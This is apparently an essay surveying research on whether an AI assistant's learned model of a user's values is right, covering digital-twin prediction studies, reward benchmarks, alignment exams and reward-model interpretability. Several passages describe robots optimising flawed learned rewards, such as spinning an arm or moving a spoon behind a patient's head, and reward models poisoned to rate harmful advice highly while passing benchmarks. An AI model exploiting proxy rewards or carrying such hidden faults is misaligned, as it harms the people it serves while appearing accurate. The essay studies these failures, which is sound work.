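The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is slightly higher than the 71.7% in *Twin-2K-500*. But the lower rows show that the hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which could easily be chance. If people's retest consistency on these new questions were again about 0.82, that improvement would close roughly 3% of the gap between demographics-only accuracy and retest consistency.

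Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini-3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the *Twin-2K-500* data. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Models released since then might do better, but newer models don't automatically make better twins, at least on questions about biases. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reran the original *Twin-2K-500* test on six other models, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. The newest of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, scored slightly lower than an older version of DeepSeek. On questions about biases, competence can make a model worse at predicting people's answers. In one such question, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the original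 twins.

### Why the two kinds of result look so different

Answers to familiar questions are easier to predict. Someone's views on religion and family, given in an interview, help a lot in predicting their answers to a social survey, even after the researchers have removed the overlapping questions. They help much less in predicting whether the person will mind a hiring algorithm. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins on hidden questions from the same survey as the visible ones. They randomly held back 183 of 911 questions from a large German household panel. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure Peng and colleagues found using the same kind of correlation. One of the models, Qwen 3, scored 65–66% with no personal information and 76.2% with all of it.

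The German study also used different models and studied a different country, so the familiarity of the questions may not explain the whole difference in results. Its success is also weak evidence that models can predict people's values, because only about seven of the 183 hidden questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where you can often infer one fact about a person from another.

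The kind of correlation also matters. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model with no information about either of them predicts the same answers for both.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should look after their children | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Charities should publish their accounts | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| It is fine to keep a wallet you find | 2 | 1 | 1 |

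Across the three questions, the model's answers correlate 0.92 with Ana's and 0.99 with Ben's, although it has learned only that most people like parental care and dislike theft. Ana and Ben gave different ratings on every question, but the model's answers don't show whose was higher. A model can therefore achieve a high correlation across questions using only information about people in general, but it needs information about how people differ to achieve a correlation across people.

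Peng and colleagues computed their correlations across people, and they point out that the much higher correlations in the earlier interview study were across questions. Zhang and Ma found both patterns in a single dataset, *Twin-2K-500*. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance on about half the tasks.

A model's predictions can also correlate better with people's answers without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographics might answer 3 for both, while one with full information might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the second model's answers correctly show which person feels less in control. That would be enough to choose which of two people to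 send a letter about loyalty, but not to tell Ana how strongly she feels about it.

### Mistaking the average person for this one

A model can score well by giving everybody roughly the average answer, but it then gets people with unusual values wrong. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem with a personality questionnaire in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four older models (GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral) the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in the questionnaire as each person. They also ran the models without any posts.

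The posts often made little difference to accuracy. When Gemma predicted people's openness to experience, its average error on a five-point scale was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. GPT-4's error on the same trait was 0.50, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large reference population. But GPT-4 tended to describe people as open, which was right for many of them, so its error was 0.2 for the most open quarter of people but about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior".

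A simple control is to give the model somebody else's profile. If the assistant predicts Ana's choices just as well from Ben's answers, it wasn't using hers. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) did this in *VISTA* with British and American answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. Their system turns a person's answers into 32 numbers, meant to represent the person's values, and uses these to predict the answers it hasn't seen. It was correct 78.9% of the time with the right person's numbers, 72.7% with the population's and 70.2% with another person's. On questions that divided people more evenly, the three scores were 71.1%, 58.7% and 55.1%.

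This is some of the better evidence that a value model can hold information about an individual. The gain was much smaller on a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, about two points over the population average.

Xu and colleagues also let the system choose its own questions. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight of the 131 available and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers gave. This suggests that the system learns mostly a person's broad position. The main difference it picked up between people was how religious and traditional they were. Either the other 120 or so answers contain little more information about the person, or the system can't use the information they contain. Comparing the system's accuracy with people's retest consistency would help to tell which, because a large gap would mean that people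 have stable views the system is missing.

An AI can also have a good value model and use it poorly. When the researchers used the 32 numbers to steer the answers of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell to 64.9%, only 1.6 points higher than with the population's numbers. The value model alone reached 72.7% without any information about the person. The steered model was right on 41% of the answers where people disagreed with the majority, compared with 16% when the researchers put people's answers in the prompt instead. An overall score can hide this difference because people in that survey gave the majority answer 73% of the time.

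### Who should get the organ?

The studies so far have mostly tested predictions of survey answers. Two studies of organ transplants gave people harder trade-offs, and in both, simple fitted models did at least as well as language models.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people which results they would want from a system for allocating donor hearts. Each question showed two sets of outcomes. One might give patients more extra years of life, for example, while the other gave more transplants to people from poor communities. The method assumes that a person scores each option by adding up its six outcomes, each multiplied by a weight:

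score = w₁ × (years of life gained) + w₂ × (survival on the waiting list) + … + w₆ × (distance travelled)

Here the outcomes are on a common scale, and shorter distances count as better. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the program picks the next question to narrow down the rest. After about 40 questions per person, the researchers tested the weights on ten new, randomly chosen questions.

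The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the cases that people had said were too close to call. Most of the errors were on close decisions. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers didn't count it as an error if a model scored the wrong option higher by at most 0.1 on its own scale.

Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in words, and for them Zilberstein and colleagues compared the six weights with three language models that could read the explanations. The weights predicted 82.3% of answers correctly. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73.1% from the answers and explanations, and 79.2% when the researchers also gave it the weights. The difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, so it isn't evidence that the weights beat a language model that has them. But no language model used the explanations to predict better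 than the six weights alone, even though explanations might be expected to reveal the most about people's values.

The kidney study suggests how much a score of about 76% means. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used 40 choices from each of 132 people about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers trained models on everyone's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, got 77.6% right. Four open language models, Gemma-3 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-14B, got 54–58% when simply asked to choose.

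That comparison favored the tree, because it had been trained on thousands of these people's choices and the language models hadn't. After training on the same choices, Qwen-3-14B scored 76.7%, about the same as the tree. Dickerson and colleagues also tested larger models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but compared them with the overall pattern of human choices, not with held-out choices. So we don't know how well a current frontier model would do on this test.

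More important for Ana, the decision tree learned one rule for all 132 people and still predicted 77.6% of their individual choices. When the researchers showed language models a few of a person's own choices as examples, the models failed to recover that person's preferences. So an assistant that predicted 76% of Ana's kidney decisions might have learned only that she, like most people, would rather save a younger patient who drinks less.

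Without the same comparison, the heart study's 75.8% doesn't show knowledge of individuals. A natural baseline would be to predict each person's choices from the average weights of the other 25 participants. On average, people put the most weight on years of life gained (0.37 out of 1) and the least on distance (0.04). Those averages alone might predict many of a new person's answers.

### Reading a pass or a failure

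Suppose Ana's assistant passes a good version of the test by predicting her choices among charities she has never considered, beating both the average person's answers and Ben's profile, and coming close to her own consistency. It has learned something about Ana that will probably help with other choices of that kind. The test doesn't show whether this will help with choices about her flat or her friendships, since even the best current results got worse when the questions moved from opinions to money.

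Passing would not show that she is motivated by loyalty. If the local charities in her 100 questions are also the ones that show their results, the test can't distinguish loyalty from a preference for proven results, however many questions the tester hides. Picking the hidden questions at random makes them resemble the visible ones, which makes the test fair but leaves any misleading pattern in place, so a wrong model's errors may appear only when the assistant acts on it.

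A failure can mean several things too. The value model may be wrong, or Ana may have no settled preference about the charities in question. Her retest answers help tell these apart. If she agrees with herself 85% of the time and the assistant does no better than the baseline, the assistant has missed a stable pattern in her choices. If her answers change as often as they would by chance, she had little stable preference to predict. The value model may also be right but poorly connected to the system that produces the answers, as seems to have happened when Xu and colleagues steered Llama. And her choices may depend on something other than her values, such as how much she knows about the charities.

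In any of these cases the assistant shouldn't choose for her on its own, even if its account of her is true. If it wants her to trust its forecasts, it should give her, along with its accuracy, two figures to compare it with. It could tell her, "I predicted 75 of your last 100 choices between new charities. The average person's answers would have matched 72 of them, and when you were asked again, you made the same choice 85 times." She could then see that it had learned only a little about her, since someone who had never met her could easily have guessed most of her choices.

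## Which questions can expose a wrong value model that predicts well?

A value model can do well on a fair prediction test and still fail badly when a machine acts on it. The clearest demonstrations come from simulated robots, because researchers can specify the true values and see exactly where the learned model differs from them.

### Accurate models, failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they used a formula that defined good performance to decide which of two recorded attempts was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons per task and tested it on comparisons it hadn't seen. Then they trained one robot by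 trial and error to maximize its score from the reward model, and another to maximize its score from the formula.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, trained on the true formula | Success rate, trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

Poor training of the robots doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the robot that failed had learned to fold its arm and spin. The reward model gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the behaviour of the robot that usually reached the target.

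The feeding robot's mistake is easier to follow. Its reward model should have learned that a shorter distance between spoon and mouth is better. It learned to use the signed difference instead, which is positive when the spoon is in front of the mouth and negative when it is behind. With some invented distances, the two rules give these scores:

| Position of the spoon | True score | Learned score |
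|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The rules agree on every comparison among the first three rows. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the held-out comparisons came from the same kind of attempts, so they rarely included the fourth row. A robot looking for the highest score chooses that row and moves the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

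The signed difference is a proxy feature, meaning one that correlated with what matters in the data but isn't what matters itself. A held-out test checks a model where data are plentiful, but optimisation searches everywhere for the highest score. If the model overrates some situation outside the data, the search tends to end up there. Even a small error can be enough, as with the spinning arm. In the recorded attempts, faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but a robot could collect a lot of reward by spinning faster than any in the data.

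Higher accuracy doesn't always prevent this, since some models that scored above 99% also produced robots that failed. But these were small networks trained on artificial preferences, and the researchers picked the tasks because they showed the problem. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

For Ana, the risk depends on how widely her assistant searches. It stays within her record if it only repeats her monthly transfer, but if it searches every charity in the world for the highest score, it will probably find one unlike any she has considered.

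### Does accuracy predict results for language models?

Developers of chat assistants do something similar when they train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They often choose between reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, but recent studies suggest that more accurate reward models lead to better assistants only to a limited extent.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and compared its scores with the results of training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model it trained came from different base models or learned from different sets of prompts. People can't detect either mismatch from a benchmark score.

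A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model, partly because training needs clear differences between scores as well as correct rankings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model currently writes. A language model may therefore learn more slowly from a reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order than from one that spreads its scores widely but sometimes gets the order wrong.

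*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors also differ in how much they matter. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never produces has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because the language model might otherwise settle on it and never find a better one. The researchers used this theory to design new accuracy measures that ignore some of the harmless errors, then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measures usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no measure's correlation with that improvement reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. One weakness is that the main experiment used another reward model's scores as the "true" quality, though the researchers saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers.

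*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Ana's case. Each of its questions comes with two good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's own criteria. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. It had no information about the user, so this is a baseline, and a high one. Giving reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate.

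Ma and colleagues also ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by how much they improved a small language model's answers for these users. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. For older personalised benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor on this basis, which seems too generous because two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about one time in four.

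An average can also hide a specific and serious fault. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two altered models scored harmful advice higher in 86–97% of held-out pairs, but lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark. Anyone choosing a reward model by that benchmark could easily have picked one of them.

Accuracy can therefore rule out bad value models, but it can't show that a model is right. A tester who wants to know whether a model relies on a proxy has to ask about cases where the proxy and what the person actually values would lead to different choices.

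### Separating what went together

*Deep Value Benchmark* does this for language models. It gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if the wait is longer. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or that she wants family doctors. Offering her a choice between a specialist who explains everything and a family doctor who doesn't would show which she wants.

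The benchmark builds thousands of such cases. A language model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user made between two AI agents. One agent always pairs a value with a surface feature, such as harm avoidance with formal language, and the other pairs a different value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. The user picks the first kind every time. The test question then swaps the surface features, and the model predicts whether the user would pick the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

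The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and two sizes of Llama 3. On average the models followed the value 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. The models did well when researchers told them which option carried which value, so they could recognise the values even though they rarely identified them as the reason for a pattern.

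Giving a model 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. This makes sense, because every extra choice fitted both explanations equally well.

A score of 0.30 doesn't mean the models were wrong 70% of the time, because the user's choices don't settle which explanation is right, and some people do care about formal language. The benchmark also makes the value and the feature always occur together, which its paper describes as a worst case. The studies with human participants checked the materials, not this guessing task, so there is no human score for comparison. The result does show which explanation these models chose when both were available. All nine models are more than eighteen months old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. The dataset is public, so a developer can run the test on a new model.

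If Ana's assistant has the same tendency, it may favour whatever is most visible in its records. A bank statement shows a charity's address, but not the shelves and the queue that Ana sees on her weekly walk.

### A question for Ana

Her two possible motives have gone together in every donation she has made, so the assistant needs to offer her a choice that pulls them apart. It could ask something like this:

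"Suppose you could give fifty euros a month to one of two causes. One is a fund for families in your neighbourhood that never tells donors how it spends their money. The other is a clinic abroad that sends donors photographs and figures every month. An auditor you trust has confirmed that both spend their money honestly and need it equally. Which would you choose?"

Without the sentence about the auditor, a donor who is loyal to her neighbourhood might turn down the local fund because its silence makes her suspect fraud. The assistant would then wrongly conclude that she cares most about results.

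Take the two value models from earlier, one with a weight of 1.5 on "local" and 0 on "visible results", the other with these weights reversed. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that Ana picks the local option:

| Question | If she values loyalty | If she values results | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank or an ordinary overseas appeal | 82% | 82% | 1 |
| Silent local fund or clinic that reports | 82% | 18% | 4.5 |

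The likelihood ratio is the probability that Ana chooses the local option if she is motivated by loyalty, divided by the probability that she chooses it if she is motivated by results. A ratio of 1 means that her choice is no evidence of which motive she has. Choosing the silent local fund once multiplies the odds of loyalty over results by 4.5. Three such choices would multiply the odds by about 90 if the questions were different enough for each answer to count as separate evidence. They wouldn't be if all three involved the same clinic and Ana happened to dislike it.

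She may also care about both features. Weights of 0.75 and 0.75 fit her record exactly as well as the other two models, and they predict an even split on the second question. If her answers to several such questions are mixed, the assistant can vary the strength of each feature and see when her choice changes. For instance, it can ask her to suppose that the local fund sends a short letter once a year.

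None of this rules out the third explanation, that she gives because her neighbours notice. That explanation and loyalty both predict that she will choose the local fund, so telling them apart takes another question, such as whether she would still choose it if nobody could ever find out who had given. Such a question tests only the explanations that somebody thought to compare, so a value model that passes may still be wrong.

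### Ten useful questions in two hundred

It might seem that a long enough list of random questions would include the useful ones anyway. It would, but not many of them. Suppose two value models agree on 95% of the ordinary choices Ana might face. Among 200 random questions, about

200 × 0.05 = 10

will tell them apart. The other 190 can show that both models are bad, but not which is better. A test of only 20 random questions has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no separating question at all.

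Ana's inconsistency then makes the models harder to tell apart. If the first model is right but she follows her values in only 85% of her answers, it will match about 170 of the 200. The second model will match about 161.5 of the 190 answers where the models agree and 1.5 of the other ten, for a total of 163. The scores are 85% and 81.5%, which most people would call a tie. On the ten questions where the models disagree, the first matches about 8.5 answers and the second about 1.5.

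A program can find such questions by having both value models answer thousands of invented choices and keeping those on which they disagree. It then asks Ana about a few of them. A model's score on these questions doesn't estimate how often it will be right in ordinary life, so the tester also needs some randomly chosen questions.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried a more general version of this idea, in which the program tracks its uncertainty about the reward and picks the comparisons likely to reduce it most. In some of their small grid worlds, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In good attempts the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model can easily learn to reward calm water. The new method got the highest average return in five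 of the six tasks. In one task with a row of lava to cross, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method. But each average came from only five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Two older methods for picking informative comparisons were often no better than the standard one.

That program could choose only among attempts already recorded, which helps if a few of them break the pattern. None of Ana's donations break it, so her assistant has to invent a choice that does.

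Good questions can also come from the options that the value model scores highest. In the robot experiments, a single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would have exposed the flaw in the feeding model. The assistant could likewise find the charity that its model ranks first for Ana and ask whether she would prefer it to the food bank. If the model overrates closeness, that charity might be a fund that serves residents of her own building and has never reported anything, and her answer could reveal the error. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting feedback repeatedly as a system learns, which would let a person judge such cases before the system acts on them.

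### An exam for values

Brown and colleagues treat how many questions would be enough as a mathematical problem. They want a short exam, like a driving test, that any robot could take and that would show whether its behaviour serves a person's values.

To say what passing should mean, they define how far a robot may fall short. Let R be the person's reward function and π′ the robot's policy. The robot is ε-value aligned if

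V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected reward any policy could collect from situation s onwards, and V(s) is the expected reward from the robot's policy. Both measure reward by the person's function R, not the robot's. If ε is zero, the robot always does as well as possible by the person's standards, which is exact alignment. The condition must hold in every situation, so a robot that does well on average but terribly in one rare case doesn't meet it.

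Now suppose the robot has a reward function of its own, R′. Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as all the reward functions that are safe for it to have:

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

OPT(R) is the set of policies that are best under a reward function R. A robot's reward function belongs to the set of aligned reward functions if every policy that is best under it is also best under the person's. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy best, including terrible ones, so it is excluded unless the person is also indifferent between all policies.

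According to their main theorem, a short exam can verify exact alignment under two conditions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always picks what is best under R′, and both reward functions must be weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can then ask for the robot's weights, its rewards in particular situations, its estimates of long-run value, or its preferences between courses of action.

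Preference questions rule out weights. Suppose each charity has one score for closeness and another for visible results. Ana's true weights are (2, 1), so closeness counts double, but her assistant's value model uses (1, 2).

| Question | Option A (closeness, results) | Option B (closeness, results) | Ana's totals | Model's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 against 0 | 3 against 0 |
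| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 against 1 | 1 against 2 |

The first question resembles the choices Ana has been making for years, and both sets of weights give the right answer. The second question distinguishes them, because Ana would pick A and the model would pick B. B is worth 1 to her and A is worth 2, so if the model only ever faced these two questions, it would be ε-value aligned for ε = 1 but not for any smaller ε.

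In general, the weights (w₁, w₂) pass the first question if w₁ + w₂ > 0 and the second if w₁ > w₂. The weights (3, 1) pass both, although they aren't Ana's. Whether a system is aligned in this sense always depends on the situations in which it will act. Offered a choice between a charity with scores of (2, 0) and one with (0, 5), Ana would pick the second, by 5 to 4, while the weights (3, 1) give the first a higher score, by 6 to 5. The exam needs a third question if Ana's assistant might meet such a choice. Otherwise, these weights may serve her just as well as her own.

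Some exams are very short. On a simulated island with a goal, plain ground and dangerous water, two preference questions were enough to check any rational robot. They tested whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering on plain ground, and whether it preferred plain ground to water. In a driving simulation, where a program stood in for the person, the best exams classified every candidate correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot, an exam built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

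Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who makes no assumptions about how a robot chooses can never verify exact alignment just by watching what it does. A robot that picks at random between a right and a wrong action will pass ten questions about one time in 1,024. More questions make a lucky pass less likely, but no finite number makes it impossible. The same would be true of preference questions if the robot might answer them at random, and the theorem about those questions avoids the problem only by assuming that the robot is rational. If Ana's assistant has sent the money to the right place in a hundred trials, she has good evidence that it usually does so, but not proof about the next transfer.

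### Measuring how far apart two value models are

Researchers also want a single number for how far a learned reward is from the true one, so that they can compare methods without building a robot each time. Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't work, because doubling every score changes the numbers without changing any decisions, and two sets of tiny scores can be almost equal but still recommend opposite actions.

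EPIC, a measure from 2020, gets around this in steps, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe. It first removes the arbitrary amounts Φ that cancel out over time. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen spread of situations and actions, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only in scale, or in amounts that cancel, have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

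For one-off choices between charities, if closeness and results vary independently and by the same amount, scores with the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a correlation of 0.8 and a distance of √0.1, or about 0.32. If we included only charities like those in Ana's record, where the two features always go together, the correlation would be 1 and the distance 0. EPIC's definition rules out the second calculation by requiring the spread to include every possible situation and action. In practice, researchers must estimate the distance from samples, and an unrepresentative sample can again make the distance too small.

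Tien and colleagues found that when they calculated EPIC over the situations in the training data, rewards learned from noisy preferences looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect preferences. When they calculated it over the situations that the robots reached after optimisation, the rewards learned from perfect preferences looked closer.

Skalse and colleagues developed the STARC distances to give stronger guarantees. These distances account for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and they are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance also limits regret, the amount of true reward someone could lose by following the learned reward. EPIC's guarantee on regret is weaker. In the researchers' tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856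 for the comparable version of STARC.

We can't use these distances to check an assistant's claim about Ana, because one of the two rewards compared has to be the true one. Researchers know the true reward in a simulation because they wrote it, but for a person it is what we are trying to find out. EPIC and STARC are still useful for testing which learning methods tend to work, and they could show that two assistants have learned different models of Ana. If the distance between those models is small, both might be right, or both might have learned the same proxy instead of her values.

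### What the questions take for granted

A separating question works only if the value model can represent the features that matter. If "neighbours notice" isn't one of its features, none of Ana's answers can give it any weight, and her choices will be attributed to the features the model does have. Tien and colleagues tested this by leaving information about the food out of a feeding robot's reward model. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model included everything relevant. Another robot also lacked the food information but learned from the true reward formula, and it succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without that information, but the reward model needed it to learn what the task was.

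Brown and colleagues mention methods that let robots detect when their features don't explain a person's input and ask about what is missing. An assistant could do something similar. If Ana's answers stay stable when it repeats a question but no combination of weights fits them, the most likely explanation is that something else matters to her, and the assistant should ask her what it is.

The tester also has to assume that the person's answers reflect her values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, in the worst case, small biases in a model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under conditions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. That is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of human choice, but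 a tester still can't tell from this result whether Ana meets the conditions.

This assumption is less likely to hold for separating questions, because they describe unusual situations, where people are least likely to have settled preferences. Ana has never come across a charity that an auditor praises and that tells its donors nothing, so the assistant should count only answers that stay the same when it rewords the question or reverses the order of the causes. It could also make the choice real by letting her direct fifty euros of her own money to one of two actual charities that differ in the right way, though this is slower and the pair will never match perfectly.

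Finally, an exam assumes that the system acts on the same values that produce its answers. In Brown and colleagues' theorem, this follows from rationality. For a language model, it needs separate evidence. The part of Ana's assistant that answers questions about her may read a written profile, while the part that moves money follows other instructions or never opens the profile. The assistant could then answer every question about her correctly and still send her money to the wrong place.

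The tester should therefore give the assistant some of the separating questions as ordinary tasks. For example, the tester can set up a copy of Ana's account with no real money in it, where the food bank has closed and the monthly transfer is due. The assistant can send the fifty euros to a local fund that sends no reports or to a clinic that does. The tester can then compare the assistant's choice with what it said Ana would choose, and with what she chose herself.

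## What can be learned by looking inside a learned reward model?

Separating questions can test only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Researchers can also inspect a reward model to see what its scores depend on, which may reveal a factor that none of the questions tested. For example, someone who had noticed that the robot arm's reward model gave slightly higher scores when the joints moved fast could have predicted the spinning.

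The reward models used to train chat assistants usually have billions of parameters, which nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore use indirect methods, each of which needs its own check.

### Searching for the best and worst answers

One method finds the inputs that a reward model scores highest and lowest, without examining the model's internals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a model reads as a unit. Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000.

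Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. One had "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the other had "freedom". The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The second gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that words for minorities appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that annotators reject. A tester would have needed to suspect this fault already to write a question that exposed it.

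They also searched for longer answers by swapping tokens to raise the score. The first model gave "LOVE" 4.6 alone, but 9.0 with two asterisks on each side, the code for bold type. So the formatting raised the score about as much as the word itself.

The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things such as sliced bread and bike lanes. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the users' ranking was 0.29. On the measure they used, this means the two rankings put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The users weren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, so not all of the disagreement is due to the models.

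A reward model's highest-scoring word may not reveal much about how the model scores ordinary answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, and Christian and colleagues accept that one-word answers are hard to interpret. The search is best for generating hypotheses, which people then have to test on realistic text.

### Present in the model, or used by it?

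A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect the score. The classic version calculates how much the score would change if each part changed slightly, then colours each part by the size of that change. For text, researchers often use SHAP, which removes words or other features in many combinations and averages each feature's effect on the score.

Take a charity's letter with two phrases, "in your neighbourhood" and "here is what your money did". Imagine a reward model that adds 0.2 to the score for either phrase alone but 1.5 for both. Adding the first phrase is worth 0.2 when the second is missing and 1.3 when it is there, so SHAP credits it with the average:

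(0.2 + 1.3) / 2 = 0.75

The second phrase also gets 0.75. The credits add up to 1.5, as they should, but they don't show that neither phrase has much effect on its own.

Real reward models seem to depend on such combinations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close it was to the prompt in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, prediction improved from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each measurement had little effect by itself, but their interactions mattered. SHAP and a related method, LIME, suggested that the scores depended more on safe and supportive phrasing in context than on isolated keywords. A word-by-word map shows the effect of context poorly.

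*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes a reward model's internal activity for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. Huo and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict each quality from the same numbers. Average accuracy was 71–80% when the classifier chose between two labels.

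A probe can be accurate about a quality that the score ignores. In a tiny model of Ana with only two internal numbers, it might look like this:

| | Weight on "local" | Weight on "visible results" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for "local" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward score | 0 | 1.5 |

The probe would identify local charities perfectly, but changing the first number wouldn't affect any score. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't prove that the model rewards loyalty.

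High accuracy can also be uninformative. Five reward models in MRMBench had the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, as would happen if their probes always gave the more common label. Huo and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the quality of assistants trained with the reward models. But the ten reward models in that test differed only in their base model, of which there were two, and the amount of training data, so anything that improves with more data might have shown the same correlation.

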